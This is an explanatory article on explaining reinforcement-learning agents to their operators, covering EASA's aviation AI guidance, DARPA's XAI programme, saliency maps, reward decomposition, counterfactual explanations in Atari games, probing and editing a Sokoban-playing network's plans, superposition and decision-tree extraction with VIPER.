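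EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. A Level 1 system assists a person who makes the decisions, such as an agent that recommends clearances to a controller. A Level 2 system acts under human oversight, such as an agent that runs a sector while a controller supervises. A Level 3 system may work with little or no human intervention while it operates.

EASA is developing its requirements in two sets of documents. In November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the EU's AI Act and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating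 the Runway* says the first proposal also covers explainability and human oversight.

The other document, Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper (March 2024), gives developers early, non-binding guidance on machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. It distinguishes explanations for a system's users, for its developers, and for investigators after the event. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) describes these as three kinds of explainability and adds that a lack of transparency limits the use of reinforcement learning in air traffic control.

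EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June, extending its guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3. mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that under this draft, end users should get the right information, in the right detail, at the right moment, while engineers, certifiers and accident investigators would get a deeper technical view. The consultation closed on 12 August. In its conference paper for September, EASA still called the document "Proposed Issue 03" and said it would keep updating its guidance in response to feedback and research.

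Such guidance would be harder to follow with a trained network. Falcon's circles are faithful, though limited, because they mark the aircraft whose routes it actually planned together. For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, a separate program might have to estimate which aircraft influenced the network. A wrongly placed circle would mislead controllers, just as the "low visibility" caption would mislead the supply vehicle's operator.

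## Strategy and Atari games: explaining a trained network after the fact

In 2017, the US military's research agency, DARPA, began a four-year programme to develop AI systems that could explain their choices. Its aim was for users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" such systems (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. In AFCEA's *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, David Gunning, who ran the programme, describes one of its intended users, an operator whose unmanned vehicle has just returned from a mission and who wants a debriefing on why it succeeded, failed or turned back.

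Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), describe three strategies. The first is to change neural networks so that they learn features people recognize, or to train a second network to explain the original one. The second is to use models with a readable structure, such as decision trees. The third is to experiment on the network from outside, feeding it different inputs to work out roughly what it does.

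The programme assumed that people could get useful explanations from trained systems, and that these would lead to the right kind of trust. Fred Kennedy, who headed another DARPA office, put the second assumption more simply at a naval conference in April 2018. The defence news site C4ISRNET quotes him as saying that "the system has to tell us what it's thinking" and "that's where the trust gets built". Gunning and Aha were more careful. They wanted users to trust systems "appropriately", and they planned to measure satisfaction, mental models, task performance and trust separately.

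Gunning gave an example in which this worked. A network was trained to tell wolves from huskies. Researchers highlighted the parts of each picture that affected its answer and found that the answer depended on snow. In the training pictures, all the wolves and none of the huskies stood in snow. Anyone who saw the highlighting could predict that the network would mistake a husky in snow for a wolf. The experiments below tried to do the same for agents that play games.

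### How to compute an explanation

A saliency map colours each part of an image by how much it affects the network's output. One way to make a map is to blur or remove one part of the image, run the network again and record how much the output changes, then repeat for the other parts. Another is to calculate how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel.

For the small network that stopped the supply vehicle, the map would have only two entries. With fog and an obstacle, the stop score is 0.48. Removing the obstacle lowers it to −0.18, a change of 0.66, and removing the fog lowers it to −1.56, a change of 2.04. The map would show the fog about three times as brightly as the obstacle, although removing either one alone would have let the vehicle drive on. An operator who took the brightest entry as the reason would choose the misleading caption "Stopped: low visibility".

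Reward decomposition shows what an agent expects to gain or lose. Many agents trained by reinforcement learning estimate, for each possible action, how much reward they will collect from then on, counting later rewards for less. This estimate is the action's Q-value, and the agent picks the action with the highest one. If the designers divide the reward into types before training, the agent can learn a separate estimate for each type *c*, and the Q-value of action *a* in situation *s* is their sum:

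> Q(*s*, *a*) = Σ Q<sub>*c*</sub>(*s*, *a*)

The display shows each estimate as a bar. Suppose an agent in a strategy game can attack a large fort or a small one:

| Expected future points | Attack the large fort | Attack the small fort |
|---|---|---|
| Damaging enemies | +70 | +30 |
| Destroying enemies | +40 | +100 |
| Harming friends | −30 | −65 |
| Total (Q-value) | 80 | 65 |

The totals show only that the agent prefers the large fort by 15 points. The bars show that it expects to gain more from enemies by attacking the small fort, but also to do more harm to friends. If the expected harm were 30 points for both forts, the small fort would score 100 and the agent would attack it.

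A counterfactual explanation shows the smallest change to a situation that would make the agent choose differently. For the supply vehicle, that could be the same scene without the obstacle. Counterfactuals are harder to produce for a video game because most small changes to the pixels create an image that could never appear in the game. Researchers therefore train a second network to generate realistic alternatives.

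People can apply saliency maps and counterfactuals to an agent that someone else has already trained. Reward decomposition requires planning before training, but its bars show the actual numbers that determined the action, which makes it partly a native explanation. It isn't fully native because a neural network produces each number. The operator can see that the agent predicts a 65-point loss from harming friends, but not what in the scene led to that estimate.

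### Describing an agent and predicting it

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) compared saliency maps and reward bars in a simple strategy game they had built. The 124 participants, none of whom had taken an AI course, predicted each of an agent's 14 decisions about which quarter of the map to attack. After each prediction, they saw what the agent did, along with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions for accuracy.

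Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither. The two kinds of explanation seemed to help people notice different things. Of the 46 participants who mentioned that the agent was trying to maximize its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps.

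Eight participants noticed a fault that the researchers called "paranoia", and all eight had seen reward bars. The agent predicted large penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking an enemy, although it never seemed to attack a friend if it had another choice. The researchers traced this to training, when the agent sometimes acted at random to explore the game, which included attacking friends. Its estimates still included the risk of such attacks after the exploring had stopped.

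Better descriptions did not lead to consistently better predictions. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions, and no group showed signs of improving with practice. On three decisions, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. On one of these, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some participants with both explanations tried to take everything they had seen into account.

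The researchers computed a saliency map for each reward bar under each of five kinds of change, such as turning a friend into an enemy. With six reward types and four possible attacks, participants could have as many as 120 maps to take into account for a single decision. They had at least eight minutes per decision, but those given both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

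### "Why" and "why not" in StarCraft II

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) had more success with prediction. Their agent played a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, train soldiers and fight. Participants could ask why the agent had taken one action or had not taken another.

To answer, the researchers drew a diagram of causes and effects in the game. For example, building supply depots allows a larger army, which destroys more enemy units and buildings. While the agent trained, a program used records of its play to estimate the strength of each effect. To explain an action, the program followed the arrows from that action to the rewards and reported the first and last steps. For a "why not" question, it did this for both the chosen action and the alternative, then reported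 the difference. It might report that the agent built a supply depot instead of a barracks because it had one depot and needed three.

The 120 participants watched clips of the agent with either no explanation or one of three kinds of explanation, then predicted its next action in eight new clips. A right answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8 out of 16. People without explanations averaged 8.53, and people who were told only which variable an action would probably increase averaged 8.97. People given the causal explanations averaged 10.90, significantly more than either group. A more detailed version of the causal diagram averaged 10.20, which was not significantly better than no explanation.

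The paper's results section reports no significant change in trust, although its abstract claims better results on all measures, including trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that it may not be a trustworthy StarCraft player. The experiment cannot show whether people's trust was appropriate, because it did not compare their trust with how well the agent played.

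The explanations came from the diagram, which represents how the game works, rather than from inside the network. The researchers assumed that the agent would choose whatever action the diagram implied was most needed. Predictions based on this assumption matched up to 95% of the agent's actions in StarCraft. In five simpler test problems, the best figures ranged from 57% to 86%. Even an accurate prediction can come with the wrong reason, as in Motley's airstrike example.

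### Three Pac-Man agents

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) used counterfactual scenes to explain three agents that played Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pills and avoids ghosts. Eating a "power pill" turns the ghosts blue and lets the player eat them. The researchers trained the first agent with the game's usual points, which favour eating blue ghosts. They trained the second only to eat power pills and the third to stay alive.

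To generate the scenes, they sorted frames of play by the action the agent chose. They then trained a network to convert a "go left" frame into a "go right" frame, much as other networks turn photographs of horses into pictures of zebras. Training favoured scenes that looked real, that a second network classified under the new action, and that could be converted back into the original. The last condition discourages changes unrelated to the action.

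Participants saw five frames from each agent's play and chose the objects that mattered most to its strategy, earning one point for each agent they got right. People who saw only the frames averaged 0.8 out of 3. Those who could also use a slider to turn each frame into its counterfactual averaged 1.65. Those given scenes from an older method averaged 1.18.

The participants then chose which agent should play for them if they wanted to score points, or to survive as long as possible. This was the study's test of calibrated trust, and the counterfactuals made no significant difference. Huber and colleagues suggest that people also needed to understand the game. An operator can know what an agent is trying to do and still misjudge whether that will work. For example, an agent that takes risks to eat blue ghosts can earn more points than one that lives longer, but many people assume that the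 longer-lived agent will score more.

The counterfactuals did not make people more satisfied with what they saw either. People who saw the older method's scenes were significantly less satisfied than those who saw none, although they had identified the agents' strategies somewhat better. Some participants complained about visual errors in the generated scenes.

More seriously, when the researchers fed those scenes back to the three Pac-Man agents, the agents chose the intended action only 46% to 59% of the time. The figures for two agents that played Space Invaders, another Atari game, were 53% and 70%. About half the Pac-Man counterfactuals were therefore wrong about what the agent would do. The test may slightly underestimate their accuracy, because the agents normally see four successive frames, which show movement, and the researchers had to give them four copies of one generated frame.

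The scenes still improved people's understanding, perhaps because they often changed the right objects, even when they did not change them enough. That may be enough to show people that ghosts affect an agent's choices, but it would not tell an operator whether the agent will turn left if a particular ghost moves away.

### What the agent expected to see

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) found in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* that counterfactual scenes helped people diagnose an agent's failures. The agent had learned a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after an action. The researchers trained a second model to work backwards. Given an action the user would have preferred and the scene it would have led to, this model generated the scene that should have come before. The generated scene was meant to show how the world would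 have had to look for the agent to take that action.

The 70 participants watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simulated kitchen after the researchers removed, moved or blocked an object. They had to pick the object and what had happened to it from two lists, with a one-in-16 chance of guessing both correctly. People who also saw the generated pictures were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for those who saw only the video and ordinary snapshots. The group with the generated pictures also reported a lower workload and took no longer.

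The researchers had deliberately trained each agent in a kitchen that never changed, so that it would fail when something did. A model trained on the same data would tend to draw that familiar kitchen, so participants could find the cause of a failure by comparing the two pictures. A photograph of the unaltered kitchen might have helped just as much, but no group saw one. Outside the laboratory there may be no single "normal" scene to compare with, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the model may predict poorly in situations that were rare in the agent's training.

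Participants who saw the pictures also reported more trust, although every video they watched showed a failure. They may have trusted the agent more because they could now see how to fix the problem in the kitchen, which would be reasonable. But the questionnaire could not show whether they had learned to rely on the agent only in its usual kitchen.

### Changing the game to test the map

Researchers can test a counterfactual by feeding it back to the agent. A saliency map is harder to test because people have to interpret it before there is an explicit claim to check. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 such claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers. Forty of them proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour rather than only describing what it was focusing on. Only three came with any further evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps.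 Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues trained agents on two Atari games and made three testable claims of their own based on maps of those agents. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. To test each claim, the researchers used versions of the games in which they could move objects or change the displayed score, then checked whether the map and the agent's play changed as the claim implied.

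| Claim suggested by the map | What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent aims at gaps in the wall | They moved the bricks sideways, and in some tests the ball and paddle too | The gap became brighter or dimmer depending on its position |
| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score to guide its route | They froze the score, counted it down, kept resetting it or made it random | The agent's results changed by different amounts, but the map stayed much the same |
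| The Amidar agent looks out for nearby enemies | They moved enemies closer and further away | The brightness of an enemy had almost nothing to do with its distance |

If the Breakout agent had learned to aim at gaps in general, the gap should have stayed bright wherever it was. That claim was especially easy to believe because digging a tunnel through the wall is a well-known tactic of trained agents. A narrower claim, such as that the agent aims at gaps on one side of the screen, might pass the test. It would be more useful to an operator because it would suggest where the tactic fails, but nobody could have learned it from the original map.

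In Amidar, the score did matter, because the agent did worse when the displayed score jumped around. The game always runs the same way, so the agent may have used the score as a cue for its next move. The map correctly highlighted the score but didn't show which changes to it would hurt the agent's play. Measurements over 1,000 frames found no consistent relationship between how close an enemy was and how bright it appeared on the map, even before the researchers moved anything, although people watching the maps had thought that closer enemies were brighter.

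These results come from two games and one type of agent, and they do not show that saliency maps are computed incorrectly. The maps measure how the output changes when someone alters the pixels. But the agent would never see a blurred patch in the game, so researchers may learn little about normal play from its response to one. They also cannot tell from a pixel's influence what the agent takes the pixel to mean. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to suggest explanations and then testing those explanations by other means.

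### Reasons that are not in the picture

The network that confused huskies with wolves made a single decision about a photograph. But an agent's choice may make sense only as part of a series of events, and the most important of them may not have happened yet.

Suppose a Pac-Man agent is at a junction with a ghost some way off to the left. Turning left would earn 10 points from a pill on the next step. Turning right leads to a power pill, after which the agent could catch the ghost 15 steps from now for 200 points. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, the ghost is worth 200 × 0.9<sup>15</sup>, or about 41 points, so the agent turns right. The ghost has not turned blue yet, so the screen does not show that it can be caught. A saliency map might highlight the power pill and the ghost, but it could look much the same for an agent that turned right to escape the ghost. A counterfactual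 that removes the ghost might not distinguish the two agents either, since both could then turn left for the pill.

Reward bars would help here, because one agent predicts points for catching the ghost and the other predicts a penalty if the ghost catches it. But the bars would not show what route either agent has planned, if any. Any plan may be in the network's internal state, and reading that requires other methods.

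Other reasons come from an agent's past and don't appear in the current frame. The Pac-Man agents behaved differently because the researchers had rewarded them for different things, and the "paranoid" agent's estimates reflected random mistakes it no longer made. Huber and colleagues add that an agent has no set of correct answers to learn from. The reward specifies its goal only indirectly, so even a strategy that earns the most reward may not be what people expect.

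This matters most when a strange action could be either a mistake or a clever plan. An operator who sees the agent turn away from an easy pill needs to know what outcome it predicts, and perhaps what its training rewarded, before deciding whether to override it.

### Measuring what people can do

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers rely too heavily on ratings of satisfaction, confidence or understanding. These ratings do not show whether an explanation achieved its purpose, and they can depend on who answers and how the question is worded.

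Gyevnar and Towers recommend testing whether people who debug agents can predict an agent's next action, identify its goal, or say what would have to change for it to act differently. For teams of people and agents, they suggest measuring the team's results, how long it takes, and how often its members get in each other's way. They would keep ratings as an additional check, since someone who is confident but wrong may be worse off than someone who never saw an explanation.

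These tests have weaknesses too. Predicting one action reveals little about a task that takes thousands of them, and a counterfactual explanation may give away the answer to a question about counterfactuals. None of the tests directly counts how often an operator overrides the agent when it is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right.

Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, came closer to testing that decision. Their agent drove a simulated car on a four-lane motorway, and people had to judge when to take over. They were shown five clips of the agent's driving beforehand, so that each situation didn't have to be explained as it arose.

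To choose the clips, a program scored each candidate set by how well a simple model, trained on that set to imitate the agent, predicted the agent's actions elsewhere. The researchers had also given the agent a fault. It drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it either always sped up or always slowed down.

The 160 participants watched either a high-scoring or a low-scoring set of clips, then looked at pairs of paused driving scenes and chose the one in which they would take over from the agent. Those who had seen the high-scoring clips were significantly better at choosing the scene in which the agent was about to drive badly. Clips can also mislead. In an earlier pilot, people who saw a collision tended to associate the agent with collisions and overlook its speed and lane changes.

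The experiment had no group without clips, so it shows that some clips are better than others but not how much clips help overall. Participants also knew that they had to take over in one scene of each pair, whereas a real driver has to decide quickly whether to take over at all. The clips show where the agent fails but not why, so a driver who had learned to take over in the leftmost lane would not know whether to expect the same fault on a road with five lanes.

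## A Sokoban-playing network: where the plan is stored, and what it takes to read it

Clips of an agent's behaviour can show an operator where it fails, but they don't show any plan stored inside its network. Researchers have found and read such plans in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game. This took them several years, even though the network was small and they knew the game's rules completely.

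### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small grid and must push every box onto a target. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless move can make the puzzle unsolvable. For example, a box pushed into a corner can't be moved again. The levels in these studies usually have four boxes and four targets in an area of 8 by 8 squares.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) designed the network in *An investigation of model-free planning*. They chose a general design with no built-in program for searching through possible moves, and relied on ordinary reinforcement learning to produce planning if planning increased the reward. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They did not reward planning directly. The network lost 0.1 points per move, gained 1 point for each box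 it put on a target, and gained 10 for finishing the level.

The network has three layers, each with 32 "channels". A channel is a grid with one unit for each square of the board. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times. It carries activations over from one move to the next, so it can keep a plan in them. It has about 1.29 million adjustable numbers, mostly weights, far fewer than a language model has.

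### Signs of planning from outside

Researchers can give the network time to compute by showing it the opening position repeatedly before they let it move. According to the 2024 study, six of these "thinking steps" raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7%, and the gain was larger on harder levels. On the levels it solved only with the extra steps, the network without them put its first box on a target about four moves too early.

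Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar agent on levels with a trap. A box stood beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lay at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto its target blocked the corridor. The agent needed no thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels when the corridor had length 2, two steps when it had length 10, and three when it had length 14. This is consistent with the agent working backwards from the far end and taking longer when the corridor is longer.

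Early in a level, the network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every move lowers its score. The circles seem mostly to give it time to compute, though an operator would probably take them for a fault. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When they trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, those networks replaced much of the circling with waiting.

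This behaviour doesn't prove that the agent plans, because a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce it too, as Bush and colleagues point out. They count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and acts on them. They had to look at the agent's activations to check whether it does this.

### Reading a plan with a probe

A linear probe is a simple formula for predicting a fact from a network's activations. Bush and colleagues trained one to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box off it: up, down, left, right or never. The probe takes the 32 activations for that square in one layer, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results to get a score for "up". It scores the other four answers the same way, each with its own weights, and predicts the answer with the highest score, so it needs only 160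 weights. A second probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square.

The researchers trained the probes on records of 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. Most squares never hold a box, so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. They therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's "left" predictions that are correct with the share of true "left" squares it finds. A perfect score is 1. They also trained similar probes on the board itself, to check that the original probes were not computing the moves themselves.

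| What the probe predicts | F1 from the network's middle layer | F1 from the same square of the board | F1 from a 3-by-3 patch of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next box push | 0.91–0.93 | 0–0.31 | 0.40–0.42 |
| Direction of the agent's next arrival | 0.82–0.83 | 0–0.23 | 0.33–0.35 |

The ranges cover the four directions. When the researchers drew the answers on the board as arrows, the arrows usually joined into routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends and became more accurate during thinking steps. In some levels, the agent dropped an obvious route that would not work and formed a longer one. In the 2024 study, a probe for box directions predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

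### Changing the plan to see whether it matters

A probe can succeed by reading information that the network holds but does not use. Suppose fog is most common at dawn, and one unit in the supply vehicle's network tracks the time of day. A probe could predict many of the vehicle's stops from that unit even if the unit had no influence on stopping. To test whether it does, a researcher could set the unit to its midday value and see whether the vehicle still stopped.

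Similarly, to make the Sokoban agent's network represent "left" at a square, Bush and colleagues added the probe's weights for "left" to that square's activations. Suppose there are only two activations, 0.2 and 0.9, and the probe's weights are (1, 0) for "left" and (0, 1) for "right". The scores are 0.2 and 0.9, so the probe outputs "right". Adding (1, 0) changes the activations to 1.2 and 0.9, and the probe now outputs "left". The experiment tests whether the agent's behaviour changes too.

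The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Without any edits, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's weights for "never" at the squares on the short route, and its weights for a direction at the first square of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tried 200 levels of each kind and compared the probe's weights with random ones of similar size.

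| Route the researchers tried to change | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer | Random weights, across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 95% | 90% | 99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56% | 73% | 81% | 4–32% |

Results varied greatly between sets of random weights, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, particularly for boxes in the first layer. Similar edits also made the agent solve corridor levels that it otherwise failed when given no thinking steps. These edits are less likely to have worked merely by disrupting the network.

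These were simple levels that the researchers had designed themselves. Taufeeque and colleagues used harder levels from a standard collection and tried to change single moves. They tested several probes and found that prediction and influence can come apart:

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Edits that changed the action as intended | Same, in the best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 0.86 | 49% | 83% |
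| Which box the agent will move next | 0.74 | 6% | 15% |
| Direction of the agent's moves | 0.72 | 7% | 21% |
| Which target it will fill next | 0.54 | 5% | 13% |

The best-case measure counts an edit as a success if it could send the box in any of the three other directions without getting it stuck. This measure was added because the network resisted edits that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. When the editing stopped, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

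The clearest warning comes from the probe for the next box, which predicts reasonably well even though changing what it reads hardly changes what the agent does. A display based on this probe would often look right, but an operator who took it as the reason for a move would probably be misled. However, a failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the researchers may have changed too few of the activations involved. They edited only the square where the box, target or agent stood, and the rest of the network still held the old plan.

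### From the plan to the mechanism

A probe reveals the plan but not how the network arrived at it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected by hand all 96 channels of the network from the 2024 study and found that 59 held parts of the plan. In one of these, a high activation on a square meant that the agent would later push a box down from it. Another 16 channels held the next move or the positions of objects, and the researchers could not label the remaining 21.

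The researchers tested the labels by erasing what the 59 plan channels had stored from earlier moves, which reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced it by 41.3%. Editing the box channels directly changed the agent's action as intended 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe's best result. The researchers think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that only correlated with the plan.

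They could then work out from the network's weights how it builds a plan:

1. It marks the first squares of possible paths next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Each round of computation extends the paths by a square or so, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights favour going straight over turning.
3. A wall produces a negative value, which spreads back along a path that has run into it and erases the last few steps. Another path can then take over.
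4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

According to this account, the network should pick whichever route connects first, even if it is longer. Watching the agent play would not easily suggest this, because the shorter route usually connects first and the network therefore seems to prefer short routes. To test the prediction, the researchers planted two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each missing its last two squares. The network chose the longer one. When they left three squares of the long route and two of the short one unfinished, it chose the short one.

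The mechanism also explains why the network fails on long paths. The 2024 study found that the network could solve zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares and no larger. The later paper traced this kind of failure to activations that fade as a path gets longer, because training had required only short paths. Multiplying certain weights by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25. An operator could use this explanation to predict that the agent will struggle when boxes and targets are far apart.

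The explanation of the network remains incomplete. The researchers cannot say how it decides when to leave one box for another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan it picks. In 2024 they had found no mechanism for choosing between simultaneous plans and thought, with low confidence, that there was none. A year later they described one in the same network, so failing to find a mechanism is poor evidence that it is absent.

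### Why networks are hard to read

A network's units aren't labeled, so the Sokoban researchers had to work out what each channel represented by comparing it with what the agent did later. This was hard because many channels were offset from the board by a square or two, and some used negative values where others used positive ones.

A network can spread one concept over many units. In this network, six channels represent pushing a box down, some for pushes in the next ten or so moves and others for later ones. A network can also use one unit for several concepts. Of this network's 59 plan channels, 29 combine more than one direction, and one of the channels for pushing boxes down sometimes also responds when the agent is going to move right.

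*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) examines why networks share units in this way. A network may need to represent more features of the world than it has units. It can do so by giving each feature a direction, meaning a combination of values across several units, and letting the directions overlap. The paper calls this superposition.

Suppose a network has only two units to represent fog, an obstacle and a low battery. It can space the three directions evenly around a circle, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If several features are present, their values add up. (Unlike the units in the earlier fog network, these can go below zero, as the Sokoban network's can.)

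| What is present | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Fog | 1 | 0 |
| Obstacle | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Low battery | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| Fog and obstacle | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

A reading of −0.5 on the first unit could mean either an obstacle or a low battery. Someone who studied only that unit might call it a fog detector that also responds negatively to two unrelated things. If only one feature is present, the second unit's reading shows which it is. A probe for obstacles would multiply the two readings by −0.5 and 0.87 and add the results, giving about 1 for an obstacle and −0.5 for either fog or a low battery.

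The scheme works well only if the features rarely occur together. When all three do, they cancel out, and the network appears to represent none of them. Editing is less precise too, because adding (−0.5, 0.87) to make the network represent an obstacle also lowers its reading for fog by 0.5. The vehicle might then change its behaviour for a reason the researcher did not intend.

Superposition is less of a problem in the Sokoban network than this example might suggest. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on it, which are extra networks meant to separate overlapping features by rewriting the activations as a longer list with only a few entries active at once. All the readable features they found were already present in single channels, and for the agent's next moves, the single channels were more accurate than the autoencoders' features. The game has only four directions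 and a handful of objects, so the network may not need many more features than it has room for.

Language models probably have more features to represent than they have units. Elhage and colleagues note that these models contain information about people of modest fame, and presumably about more such people than the models have units. A larger model has more room but also more to represent, and Elhage and colleagues write that even arbitrarily large models could keep many of their features in superposition.

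### What an operator could use

Running a trained probe with 160 weights on a board of 64 squares takes about 10,000 multiplications, which a computer can do in far less than a second. An operator's screen could therefore show the Sokoban agent's plan as arrows before the agent moved, much as Falcon's magenta lines showed its plans to air traffic controllers.

The operator would still have to allow for errors. The box probe correctly identifies about 92% of the squares from which the agent will push a box. If its errors were independent, it would get every square of a ten-push route right only about 43% of the time (0.92<sup>10</sup>). Bush and colleagues found that the decoded plans often had flaws, such as a missing arrow. An operator who saw a gap could not tell whether the agent's plan was incomplete or the probe had misread it. The arrows also don't give reasons, so they would count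 as level 1 in the Army's three-level model. None of the Sokoban studies tested whether seeing the arrows would help a person supervise the agent.

The difficult work comes before the plan can be read. The researchers knew the rules of the game and could guess which concepts a planner would need. They could also replay thousands of levels and edit the network freely, since a bad edit did no harm. An operator at the foggy crossing has a few seconds and cannot run experiments on the vehicle. The research therefore has to be finished before the shift begins and cover whatever happens during the shift.

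New situations are a problem for that reason. Bush and colleagues changed some levels while the agent was playing. When they added a wall across its planned route, it formed a new plan in the examples they show, but when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it sometimes kept its old route. A display of the plan would help here, because an operator who saw the wall disappear could also see that the arrows had not changed. But it would help only if the probe remained accurate in the changed level, which the operator could not check quickly.

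Updates to the agent are another problem. Bush and colleagues trained new probes for each stage of the agent's training that they studied, because what the probes had to predict depended on how the agent behaved at that stage. A company that updated its agent every month would have to at least retrain the probes each time and repeat the edits that test whether the agent uses what the probes read.

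### Whether the methods can grow

In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that people can understand this trained agent's behaviour, and they have some evidence that the same is true of other networks. They trained four more from different random starting points and found the same kinds of channels and the same way of extending paths in each. They also wrote a program to label channels automatically. On the original network, it found the box and agent channels with an F1 of 0.74 against their own labels, which is too inaccurate to replace a person but could save a lot of inspection. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a network of a different design and in an agent playing a simple version of Pac-Man.

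However, all five networks have the same design and play the same game. According to the 2025 paper, other designs might learn a different method, and other games might lead to very different ones. Sokoban also suits this research unusually well because its board gives researchers an obvious place to look for each part of a plan, and they can list every possible move. An agent that rewrites software has no such board, and nobody can list in advance all the steps it might be planning.

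Larger networks are even harder to explain. A language model with 130 billion weights would be about 100,000 times as large as the Sokoban network, too large for anyone to inspect every unit by hand. One alternative is to train networks whose units each represent a single concept. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, reports that this has proved difficult and may be impractical without orders of magnitude more computing power.

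Researchers have nevertheless explained parts of much larger networks, including the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that those explanations cover simpler procedures than Sokoban planning, and that each explanation of Claude is valid only for the prompt studied, whereas an analysis of the weights applies to every input. That is a serious limitation for a developer who wants to know how an agent will behave next year. An operator deciding about a single action might be satisfied with an explanation of that action alone, if it arrived in time.

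It may also be unnecessary to understand the whole neural network. The owners of an agent that defends a computer network could train a probe to predict a single event, such as the agent shutting down the main server, and test the probe by editing the agent's activations in a simulator. This would take far less work than fully explaining how the agent plans, and could give the analyst on duty a few seconds' warning. The probe would not warn of harmful actions that its designers had not thought of.

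## Atari Pong: replacing a network with a decision tree

If a policy that people can read did the job as well as a network, nobody would need to decode the network. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) tried this in Pong, an Atari game in which two players bat a ball back and forth with paddles. They used a method they call VIPER to copy a trained network into a decision tree. They mainly wanted a policy that a computer could prove safe, but a tree can also provide native explanations, as the readable teammate in Minecraft did.

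### How VIPER copies a network

The network plays from screen images. The tree receives a short list of numbers extracted from those images, such as the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. Each question in the tree compares one of these numbers with a threshold, and the answers lead to an action: up, down or stay. VIPER builds the tree in four steps:

1. The network plays ten games, and a program records every state and the action the network chose there.
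2. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to these records.
3. The tree plays ten games. For every state it reaches, the program records what the network would have done.
4. The program adds the new records to the old ones and fits a new tree.

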